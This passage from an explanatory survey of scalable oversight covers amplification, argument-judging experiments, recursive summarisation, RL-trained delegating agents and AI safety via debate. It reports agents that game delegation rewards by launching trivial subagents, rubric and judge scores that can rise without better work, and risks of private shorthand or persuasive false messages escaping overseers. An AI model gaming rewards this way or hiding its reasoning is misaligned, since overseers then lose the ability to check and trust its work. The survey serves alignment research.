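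| Union find | 64 points in separate groups, each group with one labelled point | What is the label of x's group? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask the same about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

For example, to find where item x is after five shuffles, the algorithm asks where x is after two shuffles, asks where it is after two more, and then looks up the result of one last shuffle. The system immediately answers single-shuffle questions correctly, which is how the facts enter the training.

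Consulting a real person for every training example would be too expensive, so the researchers also trained a second network, H′, to imitate the way the algorithm splits questions. Four processes ran at once. One recorded the algorithm working with the current model, and another trained H′ on those records. A third had H′ and the model answer new questions together, and the fourth trained the model on the resulting answers. The model answered at random at first, then learned to answer questions that need no help, then those that need one split, and so on.

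The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised training, in which the same kind of network learns from correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. This is the experiment's most useful result, because it suggests that an expert who can't supply that many answers might still be able to supply enough demonstrations.

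One task, finding the first point on the way from x to y, also bears on the objection about multiple solutions. The algorithm asks the same question again, compares the reply with a second candidate, which is sometimes a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. The model could still learn the task even though the questions don't get smaller, apparently because the algorithm keeps getting new candidates and discarding bad ones. A designer could try something similar with harder questions if comparing two answers is easier than finding one.

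Christiano and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their experiment. It didn't test whether people can split real problems, because the researchers wrote the splits. The tasks had known answers, which made the results easy to check but also made amplification unnecessary. The training set already included every sub-question the algorithm would ask, whereas in practice a designer would have to construct such a set. Since the "human" was a few lines of code, the experiment also couldn't test whether distillation preserves a person's intentions.

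### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. This tests whether a group can check an answer, which is easier than producing one.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review then saw one step each. Some saw the claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

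Judges who saw only the claim guessed right for 20 of 51 reviews, slightly worse than a coin toss. The table shows the results after Ought chose settings for combining the estimates.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

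Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each column, to accept as many true claims as possible while accepting few false ones. With two other settings, accuracy in the last column fell to 59% and 55%. The experiment doesn't show that a deeper tree works better, because the extra level of subclaims changed the outcome by only about two reviews, and some judges at that level saw more text than judges at the level above. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

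In one error, the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. Several details spread across the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but no 200-character quotation contained enough of them to prove it. Ought examined nine false claims that the group had accepted, and in eight of them, judges had overlooked that some part of the claim had no evidence. The second expert could not point out missing evidence using only quotations, so Ought proposed letting that expert write explanations too.

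### Summaries of whole books

A year later, OpenAI tried a much larger task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. To keep the story connected, each call to the model also included summaries of earlier parts.

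People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. They judged each summary against the text the model had received for that step, so they could supervise the summary of a book they hadn't read. Having people read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much per training example.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these ratings too. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

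Whole books also scored lower than any single step, because mistakes made near the bottom of the tree carry into everything above. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on only the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them, although Wu and colleagues had expected it to help. Less training may therefore be needed, since the model could apply what it had learned to parts of the tree it hadn't trained on. But the result is discouraging for amplification, which depends on the upper levels continuing to improve.

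Splitting books into passages caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The earlier part of the chapter shows that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss resentment that builds up over a whole novel through details too minor to appear in any chapter summary.

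The project partly tested amplification. It used a tree and human feedback, but the model did not learn how to split the task. The researchers also never distilled the tree into one model that reads a book and writes the summary, which would have required a much larger context window. GPT-5's window would hold most of these novels, so there is now little reason to split this task.

### Splitting questions with language models

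EleutherAI, a research collective, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. When the examples in its prompt showed the intermediate steps, GPT-3 got 66% of the simplest problems right, compared with 15% when it had to answer directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 2%. In a second test, the model split a function into simpler ones, had subagents evaluate those in separate calls, and combined the results. It scored 22% on the simplest problems and about 1% on the hardest. The prompt for that test may have lowered these scores. One of its worked examples gives a function's value as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44, which taught the model to ignore what its subagents returned.

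Showing the steps didn't help with word problems, where GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22%, compared with 20% for guessing. The arithmetic examples showed how to split a problem into steps, but the model has to find the steps in a word problem itself.

Two studies from 2026 combined people with far more capable models and reversed the roles in amplification, by having the model split the question and people answer some of the pieces. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks and gave people the ones where it was less than 80% confident. The researchers tested this on 191 questions where the model was especially uncertain. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that need a web search, by 25 on questions about long texts and by 18 on a very difficult academic exam, but it fell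 by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions.

These figures may rest on a small sample, since a fall of 41.7 points could be five questions out of twelve. For the long texts, people handled only 0.5% of the subtasks, so nearly all of that 25-point gain must have come from the model's own work.

The clearest result was that splitting tasks into subtasks gave no improvement on three sets of questions about detecting deception. In some of these sets, the task was to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about gardening, and no subagent received the question about deception.

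Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using a Gemini model and 3,957 questions. They had the model state the overall objective and explain why each subtask mattered to it. Panels of three people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly without help and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% without the subtasks to 21.8% with them. People also did less of the thinking than intended. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

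This would matter a lot in an amplification loop, where the new model can learn something only when the human and the old model together correctly answer a question that the old model gets wrong alone. In the paper, Gemini alone was right on about 63.4% of the questions. The unaided panels were right on a further 13.2% that Gemini got wrong, but with subtasks this fell to about 8%. A model trained on the panels' assisted answers would improve by roughly one point and repeat most of the old model's mistakes. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini could search the web for some questions when it answered alone but not when it helped people. Neither study trained a new model on the answers, so the loop remains untested in this setting.

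*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) has experts from different fields look at the same task instead of splitting it, because many tasks don't divide easily. Each expert indicates that a particular answer is wrong, which is weaker information than identifying the right one.

### Whether small agents can reach a large idea

The experiments used tasks that one person could do with enough time. Supporters of amplification hope it can handle tasks far beyond that, and the dispute about factored cognition is mostly about whether it can.

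Yudkowsky asked how any number of agents that each work for only one day in total could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing all of them. The agents start out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He picked this example because no everyday metaphor would let someone use the method without knowing calculus.

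Yudkowsky thinks the agents can succeed only by carrying out the steps of a larger mind that none of them understands. Their good intentions would then offer no protection, because people who don't understand the method can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil. The complexity proofs for HCH give this worry some support, because an agent that performs one step of a Turing machine doesn't know what the machine is computing.

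Christiano replied that a system becomes dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever output will win approval. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He said he had never argued that a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning, and agreed that if the combined system did start optimising for the wrong thing, "we're back to square one". He said the two of them disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

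Yudkowsky also doubts that people can check reasoning step by step. He argues that anyone who could recognise, in each small step, the properties that add up to a trustworthy intelligence would already know how to build one directly. This seems too strong, since many people can follow a proof they couldn't have found. But Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence in arguments about film reviews, and those steps were far simpler than any in the design of a neural network.

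None of the experiments asked short-lived agents to build a concept that none of them had at the start, so Yudkowsky's challenge hasn't been tested directly. But language models have changed its premise. A subagent today has already learned calculus and been trained on text about Hessian-free optimisation before it receives its first question. This removes much of the doubt about capability but weakens Christiano's original case for safety, because the knowledge came from ordinary training on text rather than from a question tree that people could inspect.

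### Human organisations as evidence

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that HCH is in effect an infinite bureaucracy, and that people rarely describe bureaucracies as good at hard problems. Supporters answer that everyone in HCH is trying to help, but Wentworth replies that the same is true of most people in real bureaucracies.

His explanation is selection. Suppose an agent far down in the tree ignores its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument for it. If the argument is gripping enough, the agent above passes it on. A huge tree will produce many such messages, and the most compelling will reach the top, whether or not they are true. The persuasive text U from the objection about multiple solutions could arise this way without any agent meaning harm.

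Wei Dai questioned whether the comparison holds. Economic theories of why organisations are inefficient nearly always assume that people want different things, and copies of one person don't. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people, who mostly shared a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic where everyone trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. The housemates replaced the rules with a fixed charge per unit of risk, and most of the negotiation stopped. Their problem had been not knowing how much each activity was worth to the others, rather than conflict.

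Systems of AI agents offer a fairly clean test of this point because their agents can be copies of one model with no competing interests. Anthropic's subagents still duplicated each other's research when their briefs were vague, and companies with many subagents found that details got lost between them. Wentworth is evidently right that agents with shared goals can still have trouble passing information to each other. But Anthropic's research system also did much better than a single agent on searches that could run separately, which counts against his broader pessimism.

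Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about amplification, raised two other differences. The first is that an organisation has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while copies of a model need to learn a procedure only once, so they can use a far more elaborate one. Wentworth accepted this, and thought supporters should emphasise it more and test it. The second is scale. After 100 rounds with two sub-questions each, the model represents a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which might use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend any plan by supposing that things will change at some enormous size. Wentworth's argument is stronger here, since nobody has evidence about trees of that size.

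### How much small trials can show

In another of Ought's experiments, programmers took turns working on a puzzle, each spending about ten minutes on it and passing notes to the next. It went poorly, as Shah had predicted, and critics often cite it. For one puzzle, he estimated that this method would take more than 50 times as long as letting one person finish, or about 1,500 people, and his intuition was that they would never solve it. He was more optimistic about easier puzzles and longer turns. The programmers also worked in a relay rather than a tree.

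Supporters say that such failures are weak evidence because the trials were tiny. Ought deliberately chose very hard tasks because success on them would have supported a case for safety, while failure with a few dozen people wouldn't show that amplification can't work. A fair trial is hard to run because it takes so much labor. Ought's thought experiment needs 10,101 people for two levels of delegation, or about 2,500 hours of work on a single question.

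That is a reasonable defence against the negative results, but the positive claim still has little support from experiments on people. The defence is also becoming less relevant, because ten thousand calls to a language model are now affordable and researchers can test large trees directly. These tests have so far found gains on tasks with many separate parts, but none at equal cost on the randomly drawn programs that Lyu and colleagues used. Christiano required only that a team do better than one agent, regardless of cost. But in the exchange with Yudkowsky he also said that a safe system ten times slower than its competitors would be almost certain to fail, so by that standard efficiency matters too.

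Wentworth argues that examples of tasks that divide well don't settle the question, because assembly lines already prove that such tasks exist. To be useful for alignment, factoring has to work on most of the hard problems people would need it for. The best evidence that it sometimes won't is the loss of context in the film reviews, the novels and the conversations about gardening. In each case, the agents responded sensibly to what they saw but didn't have the information that determined the answer.

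A leader could have prevented some of these errors with a better brief, for instance by telling every subagent that the question was about deception. Wu and colleagues point out that a mystery novel is harder to handle. The ending may reveal that a detail in an early chapter matters, and no leader can identify that detail when it splits the task. Returning to the early chapters with a new question would help, but only after an agent has produced a tentative answer.

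## Training agents to delegate by reward

In amplification, people or a short program show the model how to split questions. Reinforcement learning can work without these demonstrations because it strengthens whatever ways of dividing a task earn a reward. In 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to teach language models when to start subagents, what to ask them and how to use their replies.

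### Subtasks without an answer key

The final answer to a training task is often easy to check, but checking it doesn't show which agents deserve credit. Suppose the four agents who multiplied 351 by 5019 all receive 1 if the product is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the first subagent swaps two digits and the product comes out wrong, the second gets 0 even if its own calculation was correct. The subagent that made the mistake can still get 1 if the leader notices the wrong reply and redoes the calculation. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 works, expects it to get worse in longer tasks, because a single reward at the end has to cover more decisions.

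The natural remedy, marking each agent on its own question, requires answers that nobody has written down, because a leader makes up its subtasks as it goes. For example, DeepDive, a set of research questions for training such agents, includes a long riddle about the release date of a film. The film is based on a legend connected with the last ruler of a Southeast Asian state. The dataset gives the answer, 1962, but not the name of the state or the ruler, and a leader that asks a subagent for either may word the question differently in every attempt.

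### One model at every node

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO), trained a single model to act as the root leader and as every subagent below it. RAO uses much the same set-up as Recursive Language Models. Agents write Python code, in which a leader can call a function named launch_subagent to start a subagent with a given goal. The subagent can reply with any Python object, such as a number or a list. A leader can start several subagents at once or wait for one reply before it writes the next goal. Limits on depth and on each agent's steps keep the tree of agents finite.

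Every agent in the tree gets its own reward:

R = s(own task) + λ × (mean of s over its immediate children)

Here s is a success score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. An agent with no children gets no bonus. If λ = 0.4 and a leader solves its task with three subagents, two of which succeed, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. The same leader would get about 0.27 if it failed its own task and 1 if it solved the task alone. Each subagent's reward follows the same formula, so a subagent that answers its question correctly gets at least 1 even when the root leader fails.

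The method for scoring a subagent's success depends on the subtask. In a crafting game, a program can check whether the subagent made the item it was asked for. For subtasks in reading and web research there is no such program, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the subagent's work.

The system grows eight separate trees for each task and reduces each agent's reward by the average root reward of the other seven trees. If that average is 0.5, the leader in the example is 0.77 above it, so training makes its actions more likely. The subagent that failed is 0.5 below, so its actions become less likely. Because subagents near the bottom can far outnumber the root leader, the model could end up learning mostly from them. To prevent this, Gandhi and colleagues give every depth of the tree the same total weight.

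They also tested how much the separate rewards matter, using crafting tasks of medium difficulty. The model solved 89% of the tasks after training with separate rewards and equal weights. It solved 79% when every subagent instead received the root leader's reward, and 61% when the equal weights were also removed. So rewarding agents for their own work helped considerably, at least where a program could check that work.

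### What the training achieved

In the crafting game TextCraft-Synth, an agent must make an item from a set of ingredients. Many items need intermediate items, which may need others in turn. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, only on medium tasks, once as a recursive agent and once as a single agent that couldn't delegate. They also trained the same model on DeepDive, and a larger one on Oolong-Real, which has questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games.

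| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent | Average time on tasks both solved |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks, context of 8,000 tokens | 24% | 95% | 7.1 and 9.9 seconds |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks, ample context | 20% | 88% | 180 and 73 seconds |
| DeepDive, 50 questions | 24% | 40% | 13 and 233 seconds |
| Oolong-Real, average score out of 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 13 and 175 seconds |

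With 8,000 tokens of context, the single agent solved none of the hard tasks. With 256,000 tokens, enough for any task in the game, it still solved only 20%, so running out of room doesn't fully explain its failures. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, it succeeded at least once on only 48% of them, which didn't close the gap with the recursive agent, and it took about twice as many steps.

However, the game suits recursion unusually well because each subtask is a smaller task of the same kind. A model trained on medium tasks can handle a hard one by splitting it until the pieces resemble those it was trained on. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that real work often requires subtasks of quite different kinds, such as searching, writing and debugging.

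DeepDive is closer to such work, but its results are less clear. The gain of 16 percentage points is eight questions out of 50. On the questions both agents solved, the recursive one took 18 times as long and used 28 times as many tokens. In the crafting game, 84% of subagents ran alongside others, but in DeepDive fewer than 2% did, because each step of a riddle depends on the answer to the one before. Gandhi and colleagues report no comparison with repeated single-agent attempts on DeepDive, so it is unclear how much of the gain a single agent could have achieved with the same number of tokens. On an easy test that only required finding one email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

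### Needless subagents

The mean in the reward formula is important. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus based on the number of children that succeeded, again with λ at 0.4. The table shows the reward a leader would get under each version.

| What happens | Bonus for the number of successes | Bonus for the success rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The leader solves the task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The leader solves it, and two of three subagents succeed | 1.8 | 1.27 |
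| The leader solves it and also has ten trivial subtasks done | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| The leader fails but has ten trivial subtasks done | 4.0 | 0.4 |

When the bonus depends on the number of subtasks, a leader that fails its task but hands out ten trivial subtasks gets four times the reward of one that solves the task without delegating. The model learned to exploit this within 50 training steps. It launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, which made each training step take longer, and its success rate fell sharply after step 40. Training stayed stable when the bonus depended on the subtasks' success rate instead.

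Rewarding the success rate removes the reason to start many subagents, but it still favours easy subtasks. One trivial subtask earns the full bonus of 0.4, while a sensible three-way split with one failure earns 0.27. The safest setting is λ = 0, which Gandhi and colleagues used for their main results on the crafting game and DeepDive. They could do so because the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from. The model's instructions for the crafting game also strongly recommended delegating.

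The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describes the same danger in a much larger system. Kimi K2.5 is a model with about a trillion parameters, and its Agent Swarm mode lets a leader start many subagents in parallel. Left to itself, a leader in training tends to settle into doing everything alone. The Kimi Team therefore rewards it for starting subagents, which could teach it to start them without dividing the work in any meaningful way. To discourage this "spurious parallelism", a second bonus depends on the share of subtasks that subagents finish:

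reward = λ₁ × (starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The second bonus doesn't remove the problem, because a subagent can finish a trivial subtask too. Shrinking both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training is probably the more important safeguard, since it leaves only the reward for the final result. As Zhang notes, the Kimi Team hasn't published how quickly they shrink.

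The Kimi Team also limits the time a task may take, measured in critical steps. Suppose a leader takes one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. They run in parallel, so only the slowest counts, and the total is 41. Ten extra subagents with trivial jobs would leave the total at 41, so the leader gains nothing from them. Splitting the 40-step job evenly between two subagents would reduce it to 21. This measure rewards useful splits, but it doesn't count wasted work by subagents that finish before the slowest one.

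Zhang's survey lists several other ways agents can exploit rewards. When the whole team shares a reward, a subagent can collect it without doing anything. Agents make redundant tool calls when those calls earn rewards, and write longer messages when a judge scores them. A judge from the same model family as the agents may also drift with them during training until its scores become unreliable.

### Rubrics written before the work

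A judge's yes or no can't separate a clean solution from a barely adequate one. It also gives no indication of whether the subtask was worth creating, and using a judge for every subagent in every tree is expensive. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, have the leader write the marking scheme instead. Their method, SERA, works as follows:

1. When a leader creates a subtask, it also writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1.
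2. The system freezes the rubric before the subagent starts, so the leader can't fit the criteria to whatever the subagent ends up doing.
3. After the subagent stops, a separate call to the same model decides whether it completed the subtask. If it did, the model scores each criterion from 0 to 1.
4. The weighted sum of these scores is the subagent's reward. An incomplete subtask earns 0.

For the riddle about the Southeast Asian state, a leader might give a weight of 0.2 to naming a single state, 0.5 to showing that Europeans conquered it in the early 16th century, and 0.3 to citing a source for its last ruler. A subagent that fully meets the first two criteria and half meets the third scores 0.85.

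An untrained model writes rubrics of uneven quality, so it needs training in this too. The final reward is already available for this, but using it is risky because the same weights write the rubric, do the subtask and award the marks. If the leader writes an easy criterion such as "the subagent returns an answer", every subagent that returns something gets full marks. If the tree then succeeds for some other reason, the final reward makes the model more likely to write easy rubrics, and the full marks make it more likely to repeat whatever the subagent did. Scores could keep rising without any improvement in the work, because nothing in this process checks whether better work gets higher marks under the rubric. None of the variants that Lyu, Li and colleagues report trains rubrics this way, so the danger is plausible but untested.

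SERA instead trains rubric writing on verified outcomes. The system saves the state of the game at the moment of delegation and has the same subtask done eight times. A program or an outside judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the frozen rubric should score the successes higher. For every pair of a success and a failure, the penalty is

max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

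where δ is the smallest acceptable gap. With δ = 0.2, scores of 0.85 and 0.5 bring no penalty, while 0.6 and 0.5 bring a penalty of 0.1. The undemanding rubric gives both attempts 1 and incurs the full 0.2. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the system skips them.

Verifying the outcomes matters. In one variant, Lyu, Li and colleagues added a reward for rubrics that spread the scores widely, and average success on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A rubric that ranks failures above successes spreads the scores as widely as a good one.

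Agents also receive a reward for delegating. If the root task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves (agents with no subagents) that lie below it. A delegation that leads to six of ten leaves earns 0.6, so delegating a trivial task earns little. But a leader that forwards its whole task unchanged to one subagent earns the full 1, because every leaf then lies below that delegation. The tree's three-level limit prevents agents from repeating this many times.

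Lyu, Li and colleagues compared SERA with RAO on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game where agents share a kitchen and may need the same knife or stove. The figures are average success rates over three training runs.

| Subagents' reward | Trains rubric writing | Rewards splitting | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Success or failure (RAO) | No | No | 68.93% | 51.93% |
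| Rubric score | No | No | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Rubric score | Yes | No | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Rubric score (full SERA) | Yes | Yes | 74.31% | 65.07% |

The full SERA method beat RAO by 5.38 points on the crafting game and 13.14 on the cooking game. In the cooking game, untrained rubrics gave no benefit, but training them added about 9 points. The reward for splitting tasks also helped there, but it made no clear difference in the crafting game, where subtasks depend less on each other. SERA needed about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge in the cooking game, although training took nearly twice as long.

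These experiments used one small model and two artificial games, but they separate the effect of training from the effect of having subagents, which RAO's own results did not. When Lyu, Li and colleagues let the untrained model delegate, its success rate on the crafting game rose only from 23% to 26%, while RAO training raised it to 69%.

### Training the leader alone or everyone together

RAO and SERA train leaders and subagents together, but the Kimi Team trained only the leader of its Agent Swarm. The subagents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and the leader treats their replies as outside information, much like search results. This avoids having to decide which subagent deserves credit. It also keeps training steadier, because the leader doesn't have to adjust to subagents that are also changing.

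On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4 and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6. A single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9, so much of that gap comes from how the agent manages its context. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 and reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. The Kimi Team doesn't report how an untrained leader performs with the same subagents, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training.

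*General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a method called SELFCEST. The leader spawns "clones" that share its weights but not its memory. The leader and all the clones receive the same reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer minus penalties for long outputs.

This brings back the credit problem in full. In one arithmetic task, clones correctly worked out the three main terms of a long expression, but the last clone added them up wrongly, and training penalised every clone. The other three attempts at the problem succeeded with nearly the same subtasks, so their rewards partly cancelled the penalties.

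A second, more serious difficulty was that some clones returned nothing usable, and whenever the leader succeeded anyway, training reinforced what they had done. Li and colleagues added a simple gate that includes a clone in training only if software can find an answer in its reply. Without the gate, five of eight training runs ended with a model that was worse than the starting model and could no longer call tools. The other three runs were very unstable.

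A more precise gate, which credited a clone only when its answer appeared in the leader's later reasoning, did worse. The leader sometimes arrived at the same text independently, and the clone still got credit. The best run with this gate reached 40% accuracy, compared with 86% for the simple gate.

With the simple gate, SELFCEST worked fairly well. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a mix of mathematics problems, its accuracy on long arithmetic rose from 68% to 83%. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy stayed at 47%, but it used less than half as many tokens.

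Freezing the subagents is the simpler choice when they are already good at their work, as they were for Kimi K2.5, but frozen subagents can't learn to write replies that suit the leader. Training the subagents along with the leader lets them learn this, and RAO's tests suggest that joint training works better when each subagent has its own reward.

### Whether the messages stay readable

All four methods change how agents write to each other, because briefs and replies that lead to reward become more common. To follow the reasoning, an overseer needs messages that are clear to someone outside the system, but none of the four reward formulas includes a term for that clarity.

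| Method | What the rewards cover | Closest thing to a reward for clarity |
| :- | :- | :- |
| RAO | Success on the agent's own task, and sometimes its children's success | A judge that fails pointless delegation |
| SERA | Rubric scores, rubrics that rank attempts correctly, share of leaves | Criteria in ordinary language |
| Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm | The final result, and early in training the starting and finishing of subtasks | None for messages between agents |
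| SELFCEST | A correct final answer, with penalties for length | Replies in which software can find an answer |

RAO comes nearest in its DeepDive training, where the judge is instructed to fail a subagent, even one with the right answer, if it merely forwarded its goal to others or delegated wastefully. Good subtasks must be concrete and not overlap. On Oolong-Real, the judge also fails a subagent that searched for keywords when it should have read the text or had other subagents read it. These rules reward the way an agent works as well as its answer, which is close to what Ought wanted, except that a language model does the checking. They probably encourage readable goals as a side effect, since the judge has to understand a goal to approve it. But a subagent could still split its task sensibly and send back a list of numbers with no explanation.

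SERA's rubrics could be useful to an overseer because they record what the leader expected before the subagent started. However, training rewards the rubrics only for ranking attempts correctly, and the same model writes and applies them. A criterion could become hard for people to understand and still earn full reward, as long as the model could apply it correctly.

The Kimi Team trained Kimi K2.5 to give users helpful replies with a suitable level of detail, but its report doesn't describe grading the leader's briefs to subagents in this way. SELFCEST encourages brevity by limiting each clone's reply to 256 bytes, or roughly 40 words of English, and by reducing the reward of both the leader and the clones for long outputs. Software can find the answer in such a short reply, but a person may not be able to tell where the answer came from.

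None of the four papers reports that agents developed a private shorthand. The risk seems greater when all the agents train together, because the writer and reader of a message change at the same time and could settle on abbreviations that only they understand. Freezing the subagents gives some protection because the leader has to write briefs that an earlier version of the model, trained on ordinary text, can follow. SELFCEST also slightly penalizes drifting from the original model, which should help keep its language ordinary.

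A developer could add a reward for clarity, but there is little prior work to build on. In Zhang's survey, only two of the 84 works attach a training signal to individual messages, and only one estimates how much a particular message contributed to the result. Agents could also learn to fool a judge of clarity with the padding Zhang describes, writing longer messages that explain no more.

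## Debate: questioning agents that oppose each other

A judge who sees only what an agent chose to write is easy to fool, whether the agent pads its messages or hides a mistake. Debate adds a second agent that earns its reward by exposing the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for training AI on questions that people can't judge directly. The game works as follows:

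1. Two agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. Whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

Both agents can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. After training, developers can use the agent's answer without running the debate, because the agent has learned to give answers that would survive a challenge.

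Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater responds to the other's last statement, so the judge never reads a full list of arguments about Alaska and Bali. If Alice abandons her objection and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali beats Alaska.

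### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how much work debate can save the judge. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She has to split this into one claim for each half of the range, with counts that add up to 7, and Bob picks the claim he thinks is false.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob challenges |
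| :- | :- | :- |
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair adds up and then tests a single number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. If she had said 6 and split it truthfully, Bob would have lost whichever part he pointed to.

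A tree of subagents that counted the same primes would have to visit every node.

| Size of the range | Nodes in the full tree | Nodes on the debate's path | Numbers the judge tests |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 16 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| About a million (2²⁰) | About 2 million | 21 | 1 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 101 | 1 |

The judge's work grows so slowly because Bob does the searching. To pick the right half each time, he has to know how many primes it contains. The method therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as something to test in each setting.

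### What debate can decide in theory

The complexity result replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and the algorithm checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. Letting an opponent reply adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy, and so does each further reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

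The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. In practice, the theorem suggests that a weak judge need not limit what the agents can learn, as long as they are good enough at finding each other's mistakes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) strengthens the part about the judge by proving that any problem debate can decide needs only about log n steps of the judge's attention, where n is the size of the problem.

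The original paper's only experiment was much more modest. Agents took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that received no other input. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### A tree that exists and a tree that someone finds

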